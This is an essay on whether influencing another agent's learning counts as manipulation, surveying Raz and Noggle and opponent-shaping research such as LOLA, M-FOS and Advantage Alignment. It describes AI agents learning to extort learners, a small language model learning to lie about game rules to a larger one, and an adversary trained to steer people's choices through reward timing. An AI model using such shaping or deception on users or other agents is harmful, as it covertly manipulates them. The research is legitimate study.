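# Influencing another agent's learning process as a criterion for manipulation

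## What it means to act on how another agent learns

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from coercion, which works through force or threats, and from rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons. They disagree on what else distinguishes it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists several families of definition, each with counterexamples. One proposal classifies influence by what it acts on. An agent can change what someone does by changing the payoffs of their options or by changing how they learn, which includes what they come to believe and want. On this proposal, only the second kind of influence is manipulative.

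Suppose a café owner wants a regular customer to come in on Mondays, when trade is slow. She can cut the Monday price of a coffee from $4 to $3. The customer sees that coffee is cheaper on Mondays and comes. If the price goes back to $4, the customer no longer has that reason to come on Mondays.

Alternatively, the owner can leave the price at $4 and slip the customer a free pastry on some Mondays, without explanation. After two months she stops. The customer keeps turning up on Mondays, partly out of habit and partly because another pastry might appear. A Monday visit now pays exactly what it paid before the owner began, and the customer behaves differently all the same. (The pastries were a kind of price cut while they lasted, so the two versions are closer than they first look.)

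### Agents, incentives and update rules

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, which may involve chance. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. An incentive is the payoff the agent would get now from an option, given what the other agents do.

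A learner is an agent whose future behaviour depends on what it experiences now. Its update rule is the procedure by which it turns experience into changed beliefs, values or behaviour. People have update rules, though nobody can write one down in full. A program's can fit on one line. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, study programs that play games against each other repeatedly, and the simplest of these programs follows this rule:

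new θ = old θ + δ · ∇V

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the learner's policy, and V for the total payoff it can expect, with later rounds counting for less. ∇V gives the direction in which a change to θ would raise V fastest, and the step size δ sets how far the learner moves in that direction. An agent that follows this rule is a naive learner, which means it improves its own payoff while treating the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings. But V also depends on the other agents' policies, so what they do now affects the direction in which the learner's policy moves next. A shaper is an agent that chooses its actions partly for their effect on what a learner will learn, as the café owner with the pastries does.

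A shaper can target the learner's beliefs. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello evidence that his wife is unfaithful, knowing it is worthless. Similarly, if a program estimates a rival's budget from past auctions, the rival can lower the estimate by bidding low for a week.

An agent can also influence another's preferences. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan discusses Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends want to do it. The friends know what the job involves, but they pick up emotional cues from Tom and value their options accordingly. Some programs learn what to aim for by fitting a scoring model to people's ratings, so anyone who slips in a batch of slanted ratings changes which outcomes the model scores highly.

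Finally, a shaper can target the update rule. Someone who gaslights a friend, making her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice, changes how she weighs everything she hears afterwards. A family of algorithms called WoLF, for "Win or Learn Fast", learns faster when the agent is losing than when it is winning, so a rival can slow the agent's learning by letting it win.

These targets are not always easy to tell apart. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he took a step toward the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle treats this as manipulation of desire, because conditioning can make a person want to do something without convincing him that he has any reason to. This reading assumes, he adds, that Skinner did not simply come to believe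 that his lectures were clearer or more interesting from nearer the door, which would have led to the same behavior.

### The criterion and its source in Raz

Under the learning-process criterion, influence is manipulative when it acts on a learner's beliefs, preferences or update rule rather than on its incentives. This holds regardless of what the influencing agent intended, whether the learner noticed, or who gained.

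The philosophical source is a remark by Joseph Raz in *The Morality of Freedom*, which bases its defence of political freedom on the value of personal autonomy. In Raz's view, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that for Raz, an autonomous person is part author of their own life. This requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation, both of which subject one person's will to another's. Independence is a separate condition because someone can invade another person's autonomy without removing any of their options.

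Noggle made much the same distinction. He suggested that acting on a person's circumstances is like herding cattle, while manipulating the person is like riding a horse or driving a car.

Raz's verb "pervert", though, means making a process worse, while the criterion covers any change. Taken literally, the criterion applies to a doctor who truthfully tells a patient that a lump is harmless, since the patient's beliefs change and her options do not. Anyone defending it has to accept that result or narrow the criterion in a principled way.

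Raz's wording also covers how a person reaches a single decision, even if it has no lasting effect on how they think. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10 percent die. If that framing perverts the decision, Raz's remark applies, but the learning criterion applies only if forming an impression on the spot counts as learning.

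Raz's authority offers only limited support here. Burra notes that Raz describes independence only briefly, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls the relevant chapters extremely influential but rarely discussed in detail.

Everyday usage is looser than Raz's contrast. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, but the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with police officers who have talked him down and who recommend keeping him for observation, and the clinic admits him.

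Smith influenced the police by making them falsely believe he was a suicide risk. The admitting officer had heard the plan in advance and was not deceived, but Smith arranged matters so that the officer had no workable alternative. Noggle calls the first tactic psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation, and thinks the word "manipulation" fits both. If he is right, manipulation in the everyday sense does not require influencing beliefs, preferences or learning. The criterion is more plausible as the claim that influencing learning is sufficient for manipulation, even if other things also count.

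### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). The learning-process criterion answers only the identification question, so someone could accept it and still think that much manipulation is harmless.

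"Manipulative" is usually a criticism, and some philosophers hold that disapproval is part of the word's meaning, as approval is part of the meaning of "kind". *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) sets out the opposing case, much of which comes from the philosopher Allen Wood. A politician who deftly manipulates a heckler into silence, instead of having security drag him out, may deserve praise. And when people call social media manipulative, they seem to be explaining what is wrong with it, which would be hard to understand if "manipulative" already meant "wrong".

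Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) take a middle position in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A cafeteria that places healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers by this definition. Susser et al. think this is harmful, but that a larger benefit could justify it.

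Because this criterion is so broad, it is useful to ask separately whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong. If every influence on learning were manipulative, and all manipulation were wrong, it would be wrong to teach a child to read. That is a reason to reject one of the premises, but the example doesn't show which one.

In debates about free will, manipulation typically means reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, for example by brain surgery or supernatural intervention. Philosophers who think free will is impossible in a deterministic universe argue that living in one would be relevantly like being manipulated in this way. The encyclopedia calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips and peer pressure. The learning-process criterion concerns the ordinary kind. The gap between the two kinds, which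 is enormous for people, is narrower for programs, because anyone who controls a program's files can overwrite its entire policy in a moment. A shaper lacks that control and can affect the learner only through the learner's experience.

Three other definitions compete with the criterion. The first requires intent, so nobody can manipulate by accident. The second is based on rational agency, the capacity to form beliefs, preferences and decisions in response to reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the dominant view in philosophy as the claim that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert this capacity. The third, a counterfactual definition, compares the preferences a person ends up with against those they would have had without the influence. In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin similarly described manipulation as running against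 the target's "putative will", meaning what the target would otherwise have decided.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on influencing learners uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs vary from paper to paper. Foerster and colleagues use small losses, while *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses gains.

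| Player's move | Other's move | Player's payoff, Foerster and colleagues | Player's payoff, Garcia Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | 1 |

With either set of numbers, defecting gives a player a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, meaning the only outcome where neither player could do better by changing just their own move. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation.

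In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can respond to earlier rounds. Foerster and colleagues let each player remember only the previous round, so a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In "always defect", all five are zero. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who always defect each average −2 a round, while two who play tit-for-tat each average −1.

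Tit-for-tat also changes what defection is worth. Against it, a player who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every round after that, while a player who always cooperates gets −1 in every round. If the game goes on long enough and the player cares enough about later rounds, cooperating is the better choice. When the players don't know which round will be the last, the game has infinitely many equilibria, some cooperative and some not, and where a pair of learners ends up depends on how they learn.

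The question about manipulation arose for artificial agents with methods designed to influence how other agents learn. In most earlier methods, programs adapted to one another without accounting for the others' learning. As far as Foerster and colleagues knew, theirs was the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning that aimed to shape the learning of other agents. Researchers now call such methods opponent shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) describes as "steering the other agent throughout its learning process".

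Garcia Segura and colleagues applied the idea to language models because these models increasingly act as agents and may later train on data from their interactions with one another. They had copies of a small model play the game in the right-hand column of the table. Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 a round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and the learner earned 0.10. The learner had come to cooperate with an opponent that nearly always defected, although it could have earned 1 a round by defecting too. The payoff table stayed the same, but it is harder to say whether the shaper changed the learner's incentives, because each payoff also depends on the shaper's moves.

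In their ethics statement, Garcia Segura and colleagues use "manipulates" only for exploitation, warning of an agent that "manipulates others' learning dynamics for unilateral advantage". They also ran a version in which the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation was 6 instead of 3, with the learner's payoffs unchanged. That shaper led the learner into mutual cooperation, and the learner received 2.86 a round, compared with the 1.00 it would have received against another naive learner. The learning-process criterion does not distinguish this outcome from exploitation. If the shaper with the original payoffs manipulated the learner by acting on how it learned, then the shaper that led it into cooperation did too.

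## How an agent shapes a co-player that is learning

A shaper has to work out how its actions will change what the learner does later. Programs that do this differ mainly in how far ahead they calculate these effects and how much information about the learner they require. A game in which each player picks one number shows the basic idea.

### A game with two numbers

The shaper picks a number x and the learner picks a number y. The shaper earns y − x²/2, so it does better when y is high and x is close to zero. The learner earns xy − y²/2, which is highest when y equals x, for any given x. After each round, the learner adds 0.5(x − y) to y, which halves the gap between y and x.

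Both numbers start at 0. If the agent choosing x is also naive, it treats y as fixed. Moving x would then only lower its payoff, so it keeps x at 0. The learner's best reply to 0 is 0, so it keeps y at 0, and both agents continue to get a payoff of 0.

A shaper replaces y in its own payoff with the value that y will have after the learner's next step:

y + 0.5(x − y) − x²/2

Raising x now has a benefit as well as a cost. Each small increase in x brings in half that amount through the learner's response, while the cost of a further increase grows with x. The two balance at x = 0.5, and the learner adjusts until y is also 0.5. The shaper then earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, and the learner earns 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. If the shaper moves x straight to 0.5 while y is still 0, it earns −0.125 that round, a loss that an agent treating y as fixed would never accept.

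If we subtract x from the learner's payoff, the learner earns xy − y²/2 − x. The new term does not contain y, so the best y for any given x is the same as before, and the learner still adds 0.5(x − y) to y each round. The shaper's payoff function is also unchanged, so x and y again settle at 0.5 and the shaper earns 0.375, but the learner now earns 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.

The shaper influences the learner's learning in the same way in both games, so the learning-process criterion has to classify both cases alike, even though the learner gains in the first game and loses in the second. The loss in the second game comes from x itself, which the shaper raises only because it expects the learner to follow. The learner's adaptation does not cause the loss, since a learner that stayed at y = 0 would end up with −0.5.

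### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues gave this idea a general form. Their method is called LOLA, after the title of their paper, and it works on policies with any number of parameters. Write θ₁ for the shaper's parameters and θ₂ for the learner's, and V₁ and V₂ for the total payoffs each can expect. A naive agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

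V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the LOLA agent expects the learner to take next, η is the learner's step size, and ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to the learner's parameters. If the step is small, the shaper's value after it is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The second part of this sum is the learner's expected step multiplied by what a step in that direction is worth to the shaper. Working out how the whole expression changes with θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

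new θ₁ = old θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Without the last term, this is the naive learner's rule. The last term has two factors. ∇₂V₁ measures how much the shaper would gain if the learner's policy changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the shaper's policy would redirect the learner's next step. In the two-number game both factors equal 1 and η is 0.5, so the term pulls x upward with a strength of 0.5 while the cost of x pulls it back with a strength of x. If either factor is zero, the LOLA agent behaves just like a naive one, because it has nothing to gain from changing the learner or no means of doing so. (∇₂V₁ depends on θ₁ too, but Foerster and colleagues ignore this when they take the derivative.)

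In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that always defects gives the learner no reason to cooperate. If the shaper becomes more likely to cooperate after the learner has cooperated, the learner's next step can move it toward cooperation, and the extra term rewards the shaper for that change. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients. The agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, where mutual cooperation pays −1. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 for mutual defection.

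A LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Foerster and colleagues call LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner", and LOLA did earn more. But the naive learner also did better than the −1.99 it earned against another naive learner, so exploitation in this sense doesn't imply that the learner would have been better off without the shaper.

The basic version of LOLA needs a lot of information, including the learner's exact parameters. Another version estimates those parameters from the learner's behaviour. Both were tested in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their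 own colour when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate them.

### M-FOS: treating the learner's training as a game

LOLA looks only one step ahead, which can make it too cautious. In the two-number game, the learner will eventually set y equal to x, so a shaper that cared only about the final outcome would maximise x − x²/2. It would raise x to 1, and in the original game both players would earn 0.5.

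Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a shaper that looks much further ahead. Their method, M-FOS, treats the learner's whole course of training as a second game, or meta-game, in which a single move lasts for a whole episode of the original game. Each step goes as follows:

1. The shaper looks at the policies that both players used in the last episode and picks its own policy for the next one.
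2. The two policies play the episode, and the shaper's payoff from it becomes its reward for that step.
3. The learner updates its policy by its own rule, and the next step begins.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this repeats for 100 steps. The shaper learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over all 100, so it may give up payoff in early episodes if this raises its payoff from the learner later. "Model-free" means the shaper does not need a formula for the learner's update rule. It sees the learner's policy in simple games like this one, but in the Coin Game it sees only how the learner has played.

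Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the LOLA experiments. They trained M-FOS with two different optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing:

| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
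| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting, which can never score below −2. M-FOS played something like tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner adjusts its policy in small steps and never caught up. This is a clearer case of exploitation than LOLA's, because meeting M-FOS left the learner worse off and M-FOS's gains depended on the learner adjusting slowly.

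Extortion, in the technical sense used here, means playing a fixed policy that ties the two players' payoffs together in a way that favours the player using it. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that such policies exist in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. For example, an extortioner can ensure that its gain over mutual defection is always twice the other player's. The other player's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 80 percent of rounds and defects in the rest, which gives it −0.8 on average and gives the other player −1.4. Because −1.4 is still better than the −2 from mutual defection, a learner that follows its own payoff will accept this unfair arrangement.

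To test whether M-FOS could exploit only slow learners, Lu and colleagues also trained it against an agent that could see M-FOS's next policy in advance and play a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still earned −0.71, using a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy.

The meta-game does not always lead to exploitation. The results against LOLA depended on how the researchers trained M-FOS, even though it pursued long-run payoff in each case. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful of many candidates, produced the lopsided scores in the table. With a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS and LOLA earned −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation.

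Learners often play many games in parallel and update on all of them together, so a single action by the shaper affects how the learner later plays in all of them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) derived an update that gives each action credit for these wider effects. They found that M-FOS puts too much weight on the current episode and so loses some of the signal it needs for shaping. Their method requires no access to the learner's policy or update rule.

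### Advantage Alignment: returning good and bad turns

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to get a similar effect with much less computation.

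Their method uses a standard quantity in reinforcement learning called the advantage. An action's advantage is how much better an agent can expect to do after taking it than it would do on average from the same situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment keeps this procedure but replaces the shaper's own advantage in round t, A₁(t), with a modified one:

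A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t

A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage in the current round. S(t) adds up the shaper's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting for more, so it is positive if the interaction has gone well for the shaper and negative if it has gone badly. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later payoffs count, and β sets the strength of the whole added term. The sign of that term depends on two things:

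| How things have gone for the shaper | What the current action does for the co-player | Effect of the added term on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Helps | More likely |
| Well | Hurts | Less likely |
| Badly | Helps | Less likely |
| Badly | Hurts | More likely |

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.4 for the shaper and +1 for the co-player, and βγ is 0.9. If the co-player has recently been cooperative and S is +1, the modified advantage is −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5, and the shaper learns to cooperate in that situation. If the co-player has been defecting and S is −1, the modified advantage is −0.4 − 0.9 = −1.3, and the shaper learns to defect. This resembles tit-for-tat, and the agents that Duque and colleagues trained this way on 16-round games learned a policy close to it.

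The added term comes from Duque and colleagues' assumption that the co-player picks actions with a higher expected payoff more often, with β measuring how strongly it favours them. If the co-player did something earlier that was good for the shaper, the shaper benefits from making that action more valuable to the co-player, which it can do by following the action with something that helps the co-player. Similarly, it can make an action that harmed the shaper less valuable by following it with something that hurts the co-player.

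This makes the method hard to classify. Duque and colleagues say the shaper influences the co-player's learning "by controlling the values for different actions", but an action's value to the co-player is very close to an incentive. They also prove that, under a technical condition on how the policies are built, LOLA's extra term takes a similar form, in which the two players' advantages are multiplied, so LOLA is hard to classify for the same reason.

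With more than two players, the shaper adds up one such term for each of the others (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). Duque and colleagues tested seven agents in a game where players harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five were copies of the team's best agent, and two harvested greedily. The copies scored 1.63 on average, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a strong selfish baseline, and no other method scored above 0.94.

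### Shaping language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained several language models against copies of themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them ended up playing greedily, though they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. With Advantage Alignment, the model averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma. When the term that Advantage Alignment adds was switched off, the model averaged 1.0 and every run ended in greedy play. Two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play.

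In another of their games, two players talk and divide ten coins in each round, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player whose hand wins and 1 to the other, so the pair does best if the players tell each other the truth and the winner takes every coin. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. The small model learned to claim, when it held scissors and the large model held rock, that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. The large model went along with this.

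Piche and colleagues conclude that even larger models "can be manipulated through strategic communication". The manipulating agent was a naive learner with no method for shaping other agents, and it succeeded by lying to a target whose parameters never changed. When the researchers instead trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found that it could not exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate. In this case one agent did shape what another learned, and they write that their agent "guides" its opponents. Like Garcia Segura and colleagues, they reserve "manipulate" for exploitation.

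Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS to language models, using a model with about 2 billion parameters for both players. Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updated its parameters after every episode, but the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, so its update reflected how the learner had changed. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome, while the learner's prompt mentioned only the previous round.

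Their prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from 0 to 4 given earlier. To check that their main result did not depend on a particular learner, they trained shapers against three others that started with different chances of cooperating:

| Learner's initial chance of cooperating | Shaper's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.75 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| About 0.50 | 3.95 | 0.04 |
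| About 0.25 | 3.98 | 0.07 |

The shapers averaged 3.97, just short of the maximum of 4. Each learner would have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. The shaper in the main experiment cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation a little at a time. The shapers had to cooperate for longer before exploiting learners that started out less cooperative.

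The shaper could have succeeded simply because it had more information than the learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by giving one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in each episode. Both players still ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each. The extra information was not enough without training that rewarded the shaper for its effects across episodes.

The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30, while a shaper and a naive learner hunted stag together and averaged 3.96 each. These results come from one small model that could only make moves consisting of single words or letters, and Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that agents able to negotiate in ordinary language might influence each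 other quite differently.

### Shaping within a single game

So far, learning has mostly meant changing a program's parameters between games. Programs can also learn within a game, by using what has already happened to predict what the other player will do, which is called in-context learning. The program is still a learner because its behaviour depends on its history, even though its parameters stay the same. In-context learning is also closer to how a person adapts during a game, and experimenters have steered human players too.

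In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents of this kind can shape each other without any special method. They trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer this from its moves.

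The agents learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used a standard reinforcement learning method or a new one that plans ahead by predicting how the game will go. Two further experiments show that this cooperation depended on the agents' uncertainty about their opponents. The agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers either told them what kind of opponent they had or removed the simple opponents. In both cases, the agents did not need to get good at adapting during a game.

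Weis and colleagues then separated the process into stages:

- **Adapting:** They trained an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to identify each opponent's strategy during the game and to switch to the best reply.
- **Extorting:** They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to behave in ways that led the first to cooperate on unfair terms.
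- **Extorting each other:** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them together. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then, as their parameters changed, from one game to the next.

The second stage is a good test case for the learning-process criterion. The frozen agent always tries to give the best reply to what it has seen, and Weis and colleagues describe the new agent as exploiting this "tendency to adapt". A worse learner that kept defecting whatever happened could not have been exploited this way.

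### Why mutual extortion can end in cooperation

Training two extortioners together makes them cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues proposed an explanation, which Weis and colleagues set out in three parts. First, an agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it. Second, when two extortioners meet, their attempts to shape each other push both toward cooperation. Third, a mixed population helps because agents learn to extort by playing naive learners, then learn to cooperate by playing each other.

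In the earlier example of extortion, suppose both players insist on a gain over mutual defection that is twice the other's. Both demands can hold only if both gains are zero, so each player gets −2. But if one player keeps to its extortionate policy, the other can raise its own payoff from −2 toward −1.4 by cooperating more. Since both players are learning, both start to cooperate more. A player that did this alone would end up exploited, but when both do it, they can reach close to −1 each.

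Two learning agents can shape each other towards cooperation only if both are open to extortion. Others can't extort an agent that always defects, but they also have no reason to cooperate with it. If an agent's behaviour depends on how others treat it, they can extort it, but for the same reason they can gain by treating it well. By the learning-process criterion, two such agents manipulate each other throughout their training, and both are better off than if neither had tried to shape the other.

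Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture to train M-FOS against itself. They started with only naive learners as partners and gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. The copies ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents earned about 21 points each, compared with about 4 each for two naive learners. When M-FOS played a naive learner instead, it earned 44 and the learner lost 25.

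Cooperation is not guaranteed, however. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, pairs of extortioners using the standard learning method moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Cooperation also depends on the two sides being about equally able to shape each other. LOLA scored only −2.09 against the strongest version of M-FOS, even though LOLA also tries to shape its opponents.

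The game's payoffs matter too. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the version Lu and colleagues used, if only one driver swerves, the driver who goes straight gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA agents learned to threaten their opponents by going straight. This worked against a naive learner, with LOLA scoring 0.94 and the learner −0.97. When two LOLA agents threatened each other this way, neither backed down, and they averaged −85.96.

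## Experiments that steer people through the timing of rewards

People also learn by trial and error, and researchers have built programs that steer them as they learn. Much of this work uses a task that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) described in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and finds out after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, a program puts a reward on one option, both or neither. The participant never sees what the other option would have paid. Psychologists call this a bandit task, after the slot machine.

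The program is meant to get the participant to choose a target option as often as possible. The rules require it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the 100 trials, which prevents it from rewarding the target every time and the other option never. It controls only when the rewards appear. Dan and Loewenstein compare this to running a weekly seminar with guest lecturers. An organiser who knows which lecturers are interesting can't improve the others, but can spread the good ones across the year so that students keep coming.

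To see why timing matters, consider Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option pays and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

new Q = old Q + α · (r − old Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice earned a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α sets how fast the learner adjusts. If α is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.30, a reward raises it to 0.44 and a miss lowers it to 0.24. The estimate for the other option doesn't change, so a reward that the learner doesn't collect has no effect on what it learns.

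### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program to exploit this in people. They call it an adversary. It is a shaper, because its training rewarded it for results over the whole task, so it could place a reward now for the sake of choices many trials later. They built it in three stages:

1. They trained a small neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had already done the task without an adversary. The network carries forward a running summary of each person's choices and rewards.
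2. They froze this network and trained the adversary against it. The adversary scored a point each time the network chose the target.
3. They had the adversary play against real people. After each choice, the network updated its summary of that person's history, and the adversary used the summary to place the next rewards.

The second stage was necessary because the adversary needed far more practice than human volunteers could provide.

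The 157 people who met the adversary, recruited through the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose the target 70 percent of the time. The network chose it 76.4 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the rates may differ because the people who supplied the training data differed from those who met the adversary. They compared the 70 percent with an even split rather than with a second group of participants whose rewards came at random times.

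Simulations against the network show how the adversary steered choices toward the target. It began with a run of rewards there. Once the simulated person was consistently choosing the target, the adversary used up the other option's rewards by assigning them to trials on which the person was unlikely to choose that option. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and barely weakened the preference. If the person started choosing the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

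The adversary also adapted to some simulated people who liked to alternate. They would try the other option, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

### What the experiment held equal

Under the rule, the program assigns the same number of rewards to each option. Someone who chose the target on all 100 trials would earn 25 cents, and so would someone who always chose the other option. Someone who chose by coin toss would also earn 25 cents on average.

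The rule does not equalise the rewards that people experience. Suppose the adversary places all 25 of the target's rewards on trials where the person has a 90 percent chance of choosing the target, and all 25 of the other option's rewards on trials where the person has a 10 percent chance of choosing it. On average, the person will collect 22.5 rewards from the target and 2.5 from the other option. A person with that experience would reasonably conclude that the target gives rewards more often.

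The rule also doesn't equalise what the options pay on a given trial. When the adversary burns a reward on the other option and the target pays nothing, the participant would earn a cent more by switching, but stays with the target because of what they learned on earlier trials. However, they learned it from real payments, so the adversary influenced their learning through the timing of incentives. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate influence on learning from influence on incentives.

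### Why the adversary has to match the learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning programs using the same three-stage method, but it adopted a different strategy. In the first half of the task, it gave the target a few rewards and the other option none, which was enough to keep the learner choosing the target 70 to 80 percent of the time. Towards the end, it assigned most of the other option's rewards when the learner was unlikely to collect them, and rewarded the target more often to offset any that the learner did find.

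They then swapped the two adversaries. Dezfouli and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, on networks fitted to each kind of learner. The figures give the percentage of choices that went to the target:

| Adversary trained for | Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8 | 58.1 |
| People | 55.2 | 76.4 |

Each adversary lost most of its effect against the other adversary's learner, probably because it relied on habits which that learner lacks. A Q-learner does not tend to return to the target straight after one disappointment elsewhere, so it may find a reward hidden at that point. People often switch after several misses in a row, and a long stretch with few rewards gives them many chances to do so.

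Dan and Loewenstein had found the same thing in simulations of a Q-learner. A fixed schedule designed for Q-learning produced 64 percent target choices. One designed for CATIE, a different model of choice, produced 53 percent, less than the 55 percent from putting all the target's rewards first and the other option's last. Programs that adjusted to each choice produced 70 percent when designed for the right model and 52 percent when designed for the wrong one.

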